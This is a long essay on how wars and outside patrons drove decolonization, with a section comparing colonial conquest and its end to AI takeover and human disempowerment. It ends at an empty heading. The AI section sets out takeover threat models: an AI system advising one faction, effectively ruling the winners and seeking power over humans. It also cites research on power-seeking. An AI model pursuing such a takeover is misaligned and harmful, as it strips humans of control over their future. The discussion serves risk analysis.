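# Great-power war and outside patrons in the ending of colonial empires, and what they imply for human disempowerment by AI

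## What outside leverage means, and why it bears on AI

A colonial empire was a set of territories, usually overseas, that one state governed from outside and whose inhabitants had little or no say in that government. Historians call the governing state the metropole, but "ruling state" is plainer. Europeans built such empires piecemeal from around 1500. By 1913 Britain ruled territory on every continent, France, the Netherlands, Portugal, Belgium, Germany and Italy held smaller collections of colonies, and Japan was building an empire in East Asia. Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization as Moment and Process* estimates that about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and dependencies in 1938, and counts 163 colonies in 1913, 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995. The United Nations now lists seventeen populated territories, with about two million inhabitants in total, as not yet decolonized.

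Colonized peoples had fought their rulers for centuries, mostly without success. Rapid change came after 1945, when the ruling states had just fought a war against other great powers. The timing suggests that the colonies gained from their rulers' troubles. Outside leverage is any gain in a subject people's bargaining position that comes from the acts or rivalries of outside powers. An outside power is an actor that neither the ruler nor the ruled controls and that is strong enough to change the ruler's behaviour. It need not intend to help, as when Napoleon's occupation of Spain in 1808 gave Mexicans a chance to seek independence. A patron is an outside power that helps on purpose, with money, arms, territory to operate from or diplomatic backing.

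### How a small state held a large territory

Ruling states governed mainly through local collaborators. These were princes and chiefs who kept their positions, salaried clerks and tax collectors, and locally recruited police and soldiers. Jansen and Osterhammel remark that even at the ceremonies marking the end of British rule, most of the departing soldiers were not British. The ruling state's own troops were usually a small garrison, enough to hold the capital and the ports and to put down a local rising.

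A thin garrison was enough because the ruling state could send more troops. Rebels who beat the garrison then faced reinforcements, and European advantages in transport, communications, tropical medicine and weapons made these very hard to beat. Klose's *Decolonization and Revolution* lists some of the risings that failed, including those in Peru from 1780 to 1782, in Algeria from 1835 to 1847, in India in 1857, and among the Maori of New Zealand between 1843 and 1872. Haiti, where former slaves drove out French, British and Spanish armies, and Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, were rare exceptions. Sending reinforcements still worked after the Second World War, when France crushed a major uprising in Madagascar between 1947 and 1949.

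An arrangement of this kind costs little as long as it isn't challenged everywhere at once. A chief or a police sergeant cooperates partly because he expects the ruler to still be there next year to reward loyalty and punish desertion. Once that looks doubtful, collaborators begin to hedge, the garrison has to take on work it is too small to do, and the ruler depends on reinforcements from a home country that may be at war elsewhere or out of money. Colonized people could influence the collaborators, but they could seldom damage the ruling state's finances or fleet, as other great powers could.

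### The waves of independence

Colonies became independent in bursts, most of them close to a large war.

| Period | Who became independent | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| 1776–1826 | The United States, Haiti, Brazil and almost all of Spanish America | British war debts after 1763; French intervention in the American war; the French occupation of Spain in 1808 |
| After 1918 | Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and the Irish Free State, sovereign under the Statute of Westminster of 1931 | The First World War; the defeat of Germany and the Ottoman Empire |
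| 1945–1975 | Nearly all colonies in Asia and Africa | The Second World War; Japan's conquest of South-East Asia; rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union |

The American revolutions mostly freed settlers of European descent from other Europeans, with Haiti again the great exception. The years after 1918 show that war does not always bring freedom. The dominions, Britain's self-governing settler colonies, had sent armies to fight on Britain's side and used that service to claim sovereignty. The German colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire, whose rulers had lost the war, only got new rulers. The victors took them as League of Nations mandates, which were nominally guardianships leading to independence but which Klose judges to have been, in practice, additions to the British and French empires. South Africa, Australia and New Zealand acquired mandates too. Colonial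 rule reached its greatest extent between the two world wars.

Decolonization usually refers to the wave of independence between 1945 and 1975. The United Nations began with 51 members and had 144 by 1975; eighteen joined in 1960 alone. British and French leaders had expected to hand over power more slowly, over several decades, to politicians they trusted. Almost all the colonial experts who foresaw the end of colonial rule in Asia still believed it would last in Africa.

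Klose adds the break-up of the Soviet bloc between 1985 and 1991 as a further wave. Jansen and Osterhammel prefer to treat it separately, partly because the Soviet republics had no long-lasting international support and belonged to no worldwide movement. Klose attributes much of the Soviet economic crisis to the cost of the arms race. Together, the two accounts describe an empire weakened by great-power rivalry, with little involvement from outside patrons.

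### Four ways to loosen the hold

Outside powers could drain the ruling state's resources, break its control in the colony, penalize it for staying, or equip the people under its rule. Each possibility implies a different prediction about which colonies should have become independent, and when.

Draining is the simplest. War uses up the money, ships and soldiers that a ruling state would otherwise use to hold its colonies, even if it wins. Britain won the Seven Years' War in 1763 but was left with a financial burden that, in Klose's account, did much to bring on the American Revolution, because London tried to get more out of its American possessions. If draining matters, the colonies of exhausted states should gain independence sooner than those of states that stayed out of the war, even if the colonies were far from the fighting. Portugal fits this pattern, since it was neutral in the Second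 World War and kept its empire longest. But Portugal was also a dictatorship, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

A rival that invades or occupies a colony causes a disruption of authority, which means that the colonial government loses control. Japanese troops did this to almost every European colony in South-East Asia between December 1941 and April 1942. The disruption can also begin in the ruling country. When the French imprisoned the Spanish king in 1808, provisional committees took over government in Spanish America, at first in the king's name. If disruption explains independence, territories that an enemy occupied or cut off should become independent earlier than the same ruler's other colonies.

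A ruling state that is winning on the ground may still leave if another country can punish it enough for staying. The United States threatened to cancel Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands over Indonesia, and American and Soviet pressure ended the British and French occupation of the Suez Canal zone in 1956. If this explanation is right, we would expect rulers to give way when a foreign lender or ally they depend on objects, and to stay when they depend on nobody.

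Lastly, patrons equipped people under colonial rule. France entered the American war on the rebels' side, and the Soviet Union later gave anticolonial movements vast material help. Movements with a patron should therefore outlast equally popular movements without one, and should weaken when the patron loses interest.

These predictions are hard to test separately because a single war often triggered several of the mechanisms. For example, between 1940 and 1949 the Netherlands lost its own territory to Germany and its largest colony to Japan, came out of the war poor, and then faced the American threat to cut its aid.

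Jansen and Osterhammel sort explanations for the end of colonial empires into five models, and outsiders play little part in four of them. In those four, colonial governments planned an orderly transfer of power, national movements overthrew colonial rule, business interests found that they could exploit former colonies without ruling them, or governments shed a burden that was no longer profitable. The fifth model, "world politics", puts the main cause outside the empires, in the rise of two nuclear superpowers that left no room for the old European way of holding power. Historians usually combine these models, in proportions that differ from colony to colony. In some cases, though, the main cause was clearly external or internal. American military power destroyed Japan's empire in 1945, and before then no liberation movement had been able to challenge it. The settler dominions, by contrast,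 gained their autonomy largely because the British government changed its mind.

### Conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

Colonial history entered the debate about artificial intelligence through accounts of conquest rather than of how empires ended. The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally take over a large part of the world. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and faced an empire of several million people. For the final assault on its capital two years later, he had some 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and afterwards ruled through puppets. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a plan to take strategic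 ports around the Indian Ocean, although his opponents had more cannon than he did in several battles.

In Kokotajlo's view, these conquerors had somewhat better technology and more practice at strategy and diplomacy, but neither advantage was overwhelming. An AI system might therefore not need godlike powers either. It could advise one human faction against another and end up effectively ruling the winners.

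Readers objected that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. One pointed out that Europeans could not conquer African societies, whose people had immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The Portuguese case gives Kokotajlo some support, since neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. But Afonso wanted ports and did not overthrow the empires behind them, so the case is weaker evidence about taking over a whole society. Kokotajlo, who disclaims any expertise as a historian, offers all three conquests only as suggestive evidence.

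A later essay, *Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, spells out what the comparison assumes: developers have failed to give AI systems the goals they intended, several systems with different goals compete, some of them expect to grow weaker relative to others, and none has an overwhelming lead.

One reply to the precedent is that most colonial rule ended. If a modest advantage was enough to conquer but not to keep control permanently, humans who lost control to AI systems with a modest advantage might recover it, perhaps when those systems fought one another or ran short of something humans could supply. This argument has some force, but the conquistadors are poor evidence for it. Mexico and Peru stayed under Spanish rule for roughly three centuries, and power then passed to the descendants of European settlers rather than to the peoples Cortés and Pizarro had conquered.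 The stronger evidence comes from Asia and Africa after 1945.

Even there the parallel is incomplete. Colonized peoples could learn their rulers' science and methods of organisation and eventually match them, while humans may never be able to match AI systems that keep improving. A takeover might also end in lock-in, where some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change.

### Losing influence, and losing it for good

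Whether the reply works depends on what humans would have lost. Disempowerment is the loss of humans' effective influence over the decisions that shape their future, and it is permanent if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three existential outcomes, which are extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. People could be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and well off. Depending on AI, delegating to it temporarily, or losing control for a limited time does not qualify.

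They keep two quantities apart. One, H<sub>agency</sub>(t), describes how much influence humans have at time t, from 0 for none that is meaningful to 1 for strong influence. The other is a probability:

Q<sub>agency</sub> = P(no permanent loss of agency | F)

where F is some hazardous process involving AI. Neither is a calibrated measurement. The distinction is still useful, because a low H does not establish a low Q. Most of the colonial subjects of 1938 had very little influence over how they were governed, yet within forty years nearly all their countries were independent, including the African ones that the experts had expected to stay under colonial rule. A claim of permanence, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, needs its own account of why restoration is out of reach.

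AI systems could also gain a great deal of power without humans losing theirs. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power starts from the observation that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this argument concerns "power-to", the capacity to get things done, which one party can acquire without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and makes other people more capable too. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. An argument that AI systems' power-to will disempower humans therefore needs a further step. AI systems might, for instance, take resources that humans depend on, or control humans to use their labour and prevent their interference.

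Bales distinguishes domination from incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, and from disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Disenfranchisement comes closest to what Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Colonial rule dominated and disenfranchised its subjects almost by definition, but the damage to their daily lives varied a good deal from place to place.

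Bales also expects AI systems to want power over humans mainly within a middle range of capability. Weaker systems could not get it, and far stronger ones would gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human resistance. The comparison with colonial rule fits best inside that range, since ruling states needed their subjects' work and feared their revolts. It fits much less well for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Bales suggests that if several AI systems competed and none had a decisive lead, humans might be able to ally with some of them against others, much as anticolonial movements looked for patrons among their rulers' rivals.

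## How the world wars drained the ruling states and made them need their colonies

War drains a ruling state's money, ships and soldiers, and the losses outlast the fighting. The state also needs more soldiers, food and raw materials from its subjects, and enough quiet in the colony to send part of the garrison to the front. This need gives the subjects something to bargain with, but it is greatest in the worst months of the war and mostly disappears when peace comes. The ruler then has to decide whether to keep the promises it made when it was desperate.

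### The ruling states in 1945

Britain entered the Second World War roughly able to cover its overseas debts. In the summer of 1939 it owed about £540 million abroad and held about £500 million in gold and dollars. By June 1945 it owed £3,354 million and held £624 million, according to the British official history, *Financial Policy 1939-45* (Sayers 1956). It had also sold £1.1 billion of its overseas investments. Its factories had turned to making weapons, and its exports in 1943 were less than a third of their 1938 level.

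During the war Britain used about £10 billion more in foreign goods and services than it earned. Gifts, mostly American, covered a little over half of this, after subtracting the aid Britain gave to others. Most of the gifts came through Lend-Lease, which supplied America's allies without requiring immediate payment. The United States ended the programme almost as soon as Japan surrendered, leaving Britain, in Sayers's words, "the greatest debtor in the history of the world".

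Keynes (1945), in *Our Overseas Financial Prospects*, had just warned ministers that Britain was "virtually bankrupt" without American help. He thought it needed about $5 billion to avoid a "financial Dunkirk", which abroad would mean "a sudden and humiliating withdrawal from our onerous responsibilities" and, for a time, the rank of a second-class power. But Keynes was trying to frighten ministers into cutting overseas spending, and he added that he would be surprised if it came to a Dunkirk, because Britain would in the end take the best terms it could get.

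Britain was also short of men. It had about five million in its armed forces in mid-1945, but it could not revive its exports without sending most of them back to the factories. By the end of 1946 roughly 1.5 million remained in uniform, spread across Germany, the Mediterranean, Palestine, India and South-East Asia.

France and the Netherlands had spent most of the war under German occupation. The 1940 armistice required France to pay Germany 400 million francs a day, nominally for the upkeep of the occupying army. France had more than a million men under arms again by May 1945, but the United States had equipped most of the divisions that did the fighting. American credits of $550 million in December 1945 and $650 million in May 1946 helped France pay for imports. The Dutch had almost no troops to send to Indonesia when Japan surrendered, so the first large Allied force to land there was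 made up mainly of Indian soldiers under British command. *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World* (Thomas, 2014) describes Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium as "financially prostrate", with governments that looked to Washington for relief and put reconstruction at home first.

### What Britain bought in India, and how it paid

Before the Second World War, the Indian government owed about £360 million in London, including railway stocks and annuities, and paid the interest from Indian revenues. By the end of 1945, Britain owed India £1,321 million.

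The reversal began in February 1940, when the war was still far from Asia, with an agreement between the British and Indian governments on defence costs. India would pay for its own local defence and the normal peacetime cost of any troops it lent. Britain would pay for the extra troops India raised for service abroad, once they had left India, and for the military stores India sent to British forces in the Middle East. Britain would also pay three quarters of the capital cost of modernising the Indian army.

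These terms seemed affordable in early 1940. Later that year Britain decided to make India the arsenal for its forces in the Middle East, and at the end of 1941 Japan entered the war. The nearest battlefield was Burma. Because Britain had separated Burma from India in 1937, fighting there counted as service abroad, and Britain had to pay for it.

Britain could pay for Indian goods without sending anything to India. To buy cloth from a Bombay mill, for example, the British government would credit pounds in London to the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, which would issue rupees at a fixed rate of thirteen and a third to the pound to pay the mill. The Reserve Bank was left with a claim on London that India could hardly spend during the war, because British factories had little to sell and there were few ships to carry it. Such debts, which Britain owed in pounds to colonies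 and other countries, were called sterling balances.

Abreu, in *India as a creditor*, reproduces a Bank of England account of where India's pounds came from and what became of them.

| India's sterling, September 1939 to March 1946 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 48 |
| Received from British war spending | +1,301 |
| Earned on trade and services | +554 |
| Other receipts | +40 |
| Spent on buying back India's own debt | −300 |
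| Spent in the United States and the dominions | −126 |
| Spent on gold | −73 |
| Spent on buying railways | −34 |
| Other uses | −117 |
| Held at the end | 1,293 |

British war spending supplied more than two thirds of India's sterling receipts. Much of the rest came from ordinary trade, as Indian exports continued while British exports to India fell from £34 million in 1938 to £18 million in 1943. By mid-1945 India held about a third of all sterling balances.

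While it could, the Indian government used its pounds to pay off its debt. Early in 1941 the British Treasury compelled some 36,000 investors to sell about £60 million of Indian bonds at market prices, then resold the bonds to the Reserve Bank of India. With later, similar operations, India had bought back over £300 million of debt by 1943, so thousands of British investors no longer had a financial reason to care who governed India.

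Ordinary Indians suffered for this improvement in the national accounts. The army and the export trade took goods out of the economy while the Reserve Bank put rupees into it, and by the fourth year of the war wholesale prices were nearly two and a half times their August 1939 level. Famine in Bengal had killed about three million people by the end of 1944. Thomas blames requisitioning, rising costs, a breakdown of the province's food markets and the slowness of the British authorities. Sayers points out that the wartime burden on India was the same whether or not Britain recorded a debt for it; the debt only determined whether India would get something back.

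### What the debt was worth to India

Most of the people who bargained for India during the war were British. Sir Jeremy Raisman, the finance member of the Viceroy's government, came to London in July 1942 with a brief that *India's Sterling Balances*, a chapter of the Bank of England's war history, quotes at length. According to the brief, Britain would have to pay if it wanted to use India as an arsenal, a source of soldiers or a battleground, and "the days are past when India can with impunity be coerced". Officials in India took this line because they depended on Indian ministers, industrialists and businessmen, who could not be seen helping Britain to exploit the country. Sayers thinks that a mistake over the debt might have made these collaborators' position impossible.

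Churchill wanted to present India with a counterclaim for the cost of defending it. He asked whether Britain was to run up hundreds of millions in debt "in order to be kicked out by the Indians afterwards". He also complained of extravagant prices, although two British inquiries later found that the prices Britain paid were generally fair. In 1942 the Cabinet kept the settlement but reserved the right to reopen it. India had been willing to take on another £27 million a year and a one-off payment of £29 million if Britain dropped its larger claim, but the Treasury declined. Sayers estimates that the refusal added £100 million to Britain's debt.

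As long as the war went on, Britain needed India, and this protected India's claim to be paid. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, compared Britain's position to that of a man taking a taxi to catch a life-or-death train. The man may wonder whether he will pay the driver at the end of the ride, but he would be foolish to announce halfway that he won't.

When the Second World War ended, Britain's first concern was the American loan. Keynes asked for a gift or an interest-free loan and got neither, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an essay by British government historians. The two governments signed an agreement in December 1945, which took effect on 15 July 1946. Under the UK government's *Financial Agreement* (1946), Britain could borrow $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, repayable in fifty annual instalments from 1951. Britain made the last payment in 2006.

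The loan's conditions also affected Britain's dealings with its colonies and former colonies. Within a year of the loan agreement taking effect, Britain had to let members of the sterling area, the countries that traded and kept their reserves in pounds, convert their current earnings into any currency. It could not use the loan to pay its existing debts to third countries. It also agreed to seek settlements that divided the sterling balances into a part to release at once, a part to release in instalments from 1951, and a part to "adjust", which meant persuading the creditors to forgo it. In a bad year Britain could ask to skip the interest on the loan, but it then had to reduce its payments to sterling creditors in proportion, except those to dependent colonies.

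American negotiators thus put their own country ahead of India in the queue. The agreement did not require Britain to leave any colony. If anything, the money helped Britain avoid the withdrawal that Keynes had described. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, recommended the agreement to the Cabinet largely as a way to keep Britain's position in the world.

India would not accept a reduction in the debt. British officials had hoped to cancel about £270 million, but by early 1947 Sir Wilfrid Eady of the Treasury had concluded that they should concentrate on slow releases and low interest. A colleague had already calculated that interest of 0.5 per cent amounted to cancelling about 30 per cent of the debt. For example, a £100 debt that pays 0.5 per cent a year and falls due after eighteen years is worth about £70 at the outset to a creditor who could earn 2.5 per cent elsewhere.

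On 14 August 1947, the day before independence, Britain and India signed a short agreement. Of the £1,160 million that Britain then owed, India received a working balance of £30 million and could draw another £35 million by the end of the year. The rest stayed in a blocked account. Britain had made sterling convertible in July, as the Americans required, and was losing dollars so fast that it suspended convertibility on 20 August.

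India had limited power over Britain as its creditor, because it could not seize British property to enforce payment and a collapse of sterling would have destroyed its own savings. Britain had some leverage too. In late 1946 the Secretary of State for India hinted in a ministerial meeting that Britain could use the balances if the Indians went beyond their constitutional powers. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, saw difficulties in that, but earlier in the year he had also refused to offer financial concessions to get a political settlement. The debt probably mattered more for its effect on Britain's finances. India no longer sent interest to British investors, and Britain now had to pay for Indian soldiers who served abroad.

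### Bargaining with a ruler at war

The Indian army had 159,134 Indian troops in 1914. Omissi (2021), in *Military Planning and Wartime Recruitment (India)*, estimates that about 1.5 million men from the subcontinent served during the First World War, including non-combatants. The Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, later recalled that the British garrison had fallen to 15,000 men for some weeks, in a country of about 300 million. India also gave Britain a lump sum of £100 million towards the war, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

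Britain made concessions to India in 1917, when the war was going badly. In March the Indian government raised its duty on imported cotton cloth, over the protests of Lancashire manufacturers, and banned recruiting indentured labourers for plantations overseas. Indians joined the Imperial War Conference in London. The authorities interned Annie Besant, a leader of the campaign for home rule, in June but had released her by September. Between those months, the Cabinet agreed that Indians could become officers with the King's commission. On 20 August Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, promised "the progressive realisation of responsible government", which meant government by ministers answerable to an elected legislature.

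Banglapedia's *Montagu-Chelmsford Report* attributes the promise to India's services in the war, a pact that Hindu and Muslim politicians had made in 1916, and growing nationalist pressure. The promise therefore came from Indian political organisation as well as Britain's need for India's help. Britain could have ignored India's services much more easily if Indian politicians had still been divided.

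The promise had no date, and Britain delivered little of it after the armistice. A 1919 law put Indian ministers in charge of provincial matters such as education, health and agriculture, but British governors kept the police, the courts and most of the finances, and the central government still answered to London. In March 1919, before that law passed, the authorities extended their wartime powers to detain people without trial. In April, troops at Amritsar fired on a protesting crowd and killed at least 379 people.

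France made similar bargains. Blaise Diagne, who represented Senegal's four oldest colonial towns in the French parliament, won secure citizenship for their inhabitants in 1916 in exchange for military service. Two years later he recruited some 63,000 men in West Africa for the French army, promising rewards after the war. The townspeople kept their citizenship, but most other West Africans remained subjects without political rights.

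By 1939 Indian politicians had more to bargain with. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, had governed most of the provinces since 1937. When the Viceroy declared India at war without consulting them, the Congress ministries resigned. Britain made only a vague offer in 1940, but a much better one after Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and Rangoon on 8 March. Three days after Rangoon fell, Churchill announced that Sir Stafford Cripps would go to India. Cripps offered an elected assembly to write a constitution after the war, and dominion status with the right to leave the Commonwealth. Any province could stay out of the new state. Britain would keep control of defence until the new constitution was written.

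Congress refused the offer, and the talks broke down largely over how much power Indian ministers would have during the war. Congress leaders remembered 1919 and had good reason to want some power at once, since Britain might not keep its promise after victory, when it no longer needed India's help. They also objected to the clause about provinces, which could split the country. The Muslim League refused too, because the offer did not clearly grant a separate Muslim state.

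On 8 August Congress called on Britain to quit India. The police arrested Mohandas Gandhi and the rest of the leadership within hours. Crowds cut railway and telegraph lines across northern India, and the government used more than fifty battalions to restore order. By the end of the year it had arrested over 60,000 people. Most of the senior leaders stayed in prison until June 1945.

Barely two weeks before the arrests, Raisman had been in London to argue that Britain could no longer coerce India. He was right about supplies, but Britain could still coerce the politicians, because Congress did not control the cloth, steel and recruits that Britain needed. Mill owners sold for profit, and many recruits came from districts, above all in the Punjab, where the army had long offered a good living. Over two million Indians served, according to Jackson's *World War II and empire*. The government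 had to pay the mill owners and recruits, but it could imprison Congress politicians without losing the goods or the soldiers.

The war even made repression easier. The battalions were in India because of the Japanese threat, and the government's need for quiet behind the front gave it a reason to crack down early. Something similar happened in Egypt that February, when German forces were advancing in Libya. British tanks surrounded King Farouk's palace, and the British ambassador forced him to appoint the prime minister Britain wanted.

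Britain no longer urgently needed India by 1946, but this time it kept its promise because India had become much harder to hold. Britain had stopped recruiting for the Indian Civil Service, the small corps that ran the country, and by 1947 fewer than half its members were European. The number of Indian officers in the army had grown from a few hundred to more than 8,000. British commanders could no longer be sure of Indian units, especially after the Royal Indian Navy mutiny of February 1946 and the army's trials of men who had fought for Japan in the Indian National Army. Holding the country by force would have taken several more British divisions, and to find them the government would have had to stop demobilising and weaken its forces elsewhere.

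In February 1947, during a severe fuel shortage at home, the British government gave up three commitments within four days. It announced that it would refer Palestine to the United Nations and leave India by June 1948, and it told the Americans that it would stop supporting Greece and Turkey. The timing is good evidence that Britain was drained, since the three commitments had little else in common. India and Pakistan became independent that August, ten months before the deadline.

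Still, a shortage of troops matters only if resistance makes troops necessary. Thomas argues that the wartime protests returned to an older pattern of civil resistance, and that the campaigns of the 1920s and 1930s had already forced Britain to change how it governed. This seems right. Britain also had few soldiers to spare for Nyasaland in 1947, but it did not need to send any.

### Why the empires survived 1918

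The First World War had also exhausted the ruling states. Britain's national debt rose about tenfold, to more than £7 billion, and its army shrank from more than three and a half million men at the armistice to fewer than 400,000 two years later. France lost some 1.4 million soldiers and had a devastated industrial region to rebuild. Yet both empires grew after the war through the League of Nations mandates, which suggests that exhaustion alone was not enough to end colonial rule.

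Britain gave way in Ireland and Egypt, where its wartime demands had helped create the opposition. Parliament had passed Irish home rule in 1914 but suspended it until the end of the war. In April 1918, short of men to stop a German offensive, the government obtained the power to conscript the Irish. A general strike followed, and Britain never used it. In December the separatist party Sinn Féin won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats at Westminster. Its members set up their own parliament, and a guerrilla war began. By mid-1921 Britain had more than 50,000 troops in Ireland and little prospect of winning without many more. The treaty of December 1921 gave most of the island dominion status, but Britain kept the north-east and several naval bases.

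In 1914 Britain promised Egyptians that it would carry the burden of the war itself. It then took large numbers of Egyptian labourers and animals for its armies, often by force. In March 1919 the British deported the politician Saad Zaghlul to Malta after he asked to put Egypt's case to the peace conference. Strikes spread and crowds tore up railway lines. British commanders put down the rising with troops who were still waiting to go home, an advantage they lost once those troops left. In 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent but kept control of the security of imperial communications, defence, the protection of foreigners and the Sudan. The British garrison also stayed, which is why Britain had tanks there in 1942.

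Both concessions look like small versions of what happened after 1945. A ruling state with too few soldiers gave up direct government where resistance was most expensive to suppress, but kept the bases it cared about most. Elsewhere it was still strong enough to keep ruling.

Britain's finances were one of several things that had changed by 1945. In 1919 Britain owed the United States a great deal, but its allies owed it more, at least on paper, and it had kept most of its foreign investments. India had also given Britain money during the First World War. In 1945 Britain owed money to the United States and to its own colonies, and it had spent or sold much of what it could have used to repay them.

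Britain had also lost the Indian army as a reserve for the rest of its empire. In 1920 it suppressed a large revolt in Iraq mainly with troops from India. A generation later Indian politicians objected when Britain used Indian soldiers to help restore Dutch and French rule in South-East Asia, and after August 1947 Britain could not call on them at all. Indian independence was therefore a result of British weakness and also a cause of further weakness elsewhere in the empire. Few other colonies could have had the same effect by becoming independent.

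Outside rivals had changed even more. The victors of 1918 had no strong competitor left overseas, because Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost, Russia was in civil war, and the United States did not join the League. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union were both stronger than any colonial ruler. Japan had also broken European authority in South-East Asia, on a scale no enemy had matched in the First World War.

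There are too few cases to say how much each of these differences contributed. But the comparison shows that a war does not free colonies by itself, even when it leaves the ruling state short of men and deep in debt.

### Why Britain and France tightened their hold on Africa

After 1945, a shortage of money helped push Britain out of India but also gave it a reason to stay in Africa. Britain needed dollars above all, and some colonies earned them by selling to Americans. The Gold Coast sold cocoa, Northern Rhodesia sold copper, and Malaya sold rubber and tin. Colonies paid their dollar earnings into a common pool in London and received pounds in return. Thomas notes that Attlee's government expected colonial economic assets to help sterling recover.

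African governments could not resist as India had. The colonies that Britain governed directly held sterling balances of £447 million at the end of 1945, but British officials ran their finances and answered to no elected ministers there. In the Gold Coast and Nigeria, official marketing boards bought crops from farmers at a fixed price, often well below the world price, and kept much of the difference in London. The colonies' balances kept rising for years while Britain was negotiating over India's.

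Britain also sent money, officials and equipment to make African colonies produce more. The largest project, growing groundnuts in Tanganyika, was meant to supply Britain with cooking fat without spending dollars. The government abandoned it in 1951 after losing more than £30 million. Historians sometimes call this surge of officials and projects a second colonial occupation.

France had an even stronger reason to value its African colonies, because they had kept it in the war. Jackson points out that after the defeat of 1940 most of the "French" soldiers still under arms were African. De Gaulle's government recognised the debt at a conference in Brazzaville in 1944, where it promised reforms but ruled out self-government, even in the distant future. In 1946 France did abolish forced labour and extend citizenship to the people of its colonies, although with very unequal voting rights. Many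 West African politicians thought they could gain more within a reformed empire than outside it. The French army crushed those who rebelled, as in eastern Algeria in May 1945 and Madagascar two years later.

Belgium had the clearest financial reason to keep its colony. According to Jackson, revenue from the Congo supported the Belgian government in exile and its forces throughout the war, so Belgium did not have to draw on its gold reserves. Largely because of this revenue, "prostrate" is too strong a word for Belgium.

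The African colonies brought in dollars and also took few soldiers to hold, so even a state drained by war could keep them. Most of the land south of the Sahara had seen little fighting, so colonial governments there had not lost control, and few territories had a party that could organise people across the whole country. Thomas writes that neither the authorities nor most African nationalists saw national independence as achievable soon.

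That calculation depended on Africans continuing to accept the arrangement. Nearly half a million had served in British forces during the war, and many came home to high prices and few jobs. In February 1948 police in Accra, the capital of the Gold Coast, shot dead three former soldiers who were marching to present a petition. Riots followed and spread to other towns. Within three years Britain had conceded an elected African majority in the colony's assembly, and Kwame Nkrumah had left prison to lead the colony's government.

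## When a rival conquered the colony or the ruling country

The colonial government that faced the Accra riots of 1948 was short of money, but it still had its police, chiefs and prisons. In Jakarta and Hanoi in August 1945, most of the Europeans who used to run the government were prisoners of Japan. Although Japan had just lost the war, the Dutch and the French could not simply go back to their offices, because nationalists were moving into them.

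Napoleon's conquest of Spain had given Spanish America a similar opening more than a century earlier.

### Spanish America after 1808

In May 1808 Napoleon forced the Spanish king, Ferdinand VII, to give up the throne and gave it to his own brother Joseph. Officials in Spanish America held their posts from the king, so it was no longer clear whom they represented. Spaniards who resisted the French formed juntas, or governing committees, and a central junta claimed authority over the whole empire. Early in 1810 French armies overran southern Spain and the central junta dissolved. When the news reached Spanish America, leading citizens in Caracas, Buenos Aires, Bogotá and Santiago set up their own juntas. They argued that power returned to the people while the king was a prisoner.

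By 1814 Napoleon had lost Spain and Ferdinand was back in Madrid. In 1815 Ferdinand sent more than 10,000 soldiers to Venezuela and New Granada, and by the end of 1816 royal forces had recovered most of the mainland except the region around Buenos Aires. They could not keep it, because Spanish Americans in many provinces now had years of experience running governments and armies, and Spain was poor after six years of war at home. In January 1820 troops waiting near Cádiz to sail for America mutinied. Spain lost its last strongholds on the mainland in 1826.

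When France conquered Spain and imprisoned its king, every Spanish colony had a chance to break away, but only some colonists wanted to. Cuba and Puerto Rico stayed Spanish until 1898. Cuban planters feared a slave revolt like Haiti's more than they resented Spain.

### Japan's conquests

Japan began with French Indochina, which is now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. It sent troops into the north in September 1940, after Germany had beaten France, and into the south in July 1941. The French officials went on governing under Japanese supervision. They were loyal to the Vichy government, which ruled the unoccupied part of France and collaborated with Germany.

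Japan drove the colonial governments out of most of South-East Asia. Its troops landed in northern Malaya on 8 December 1941 and reached Singapore, Britain's main naval base in Asia, in under eight weeks. General Yamashita Tomoyuki attacked the island with about 35,000 men. The British commander, Arthur Percival, had about 85,000, but many had just arrived or had no combat role. Japan also controlled the air, and the city was running out of water. Percival surrendered on 15 February 1942. Japan captured some 130,000 soldiers in the whole campaign, most of them Indian, British or Australian.

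The Dutch army on Java surrendered three weeks later, and American forces in the Philippines held out until May. *Empires at War* (2019) lists British losses from the Andaman and Nicobar Islands in the Indian Ocean to Hong Kong and the Pacific. Thomas judges that these defeats destroyed whatever belief in European invincibility remained.

In Indonesia, the Japanese interned about 100,000 European civilians, including most of the Dutch officials. Indonesians took over many of their jobs under Japanese supervisors. The Japanese also banned the Dutch language from public life, so Indonesian became the language of government and schools. In Burma, the British governor fled to India, and Burmese politicians took over much of the civil administration.

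Japan did not intend its new subjects to be free. Roshwald's *Occupied* contrasts Japan's claim to be liberating fellow Asians from European racism with its plan for a region in which each nation would have its "proper place" and Japan would be at the head. In May 1943 the Japanese government secretly decided to keep Indonesia and Malaya for good. It gave Burma and the Philippines nominal independence that year, but Japanese commanders kept the real power. Japan's prime minister did not promise Indonesia independence until September 1944, when Japan was losing the war and needed its subjects, just as Britain had needed India.

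### Armies that outlived their sponsor

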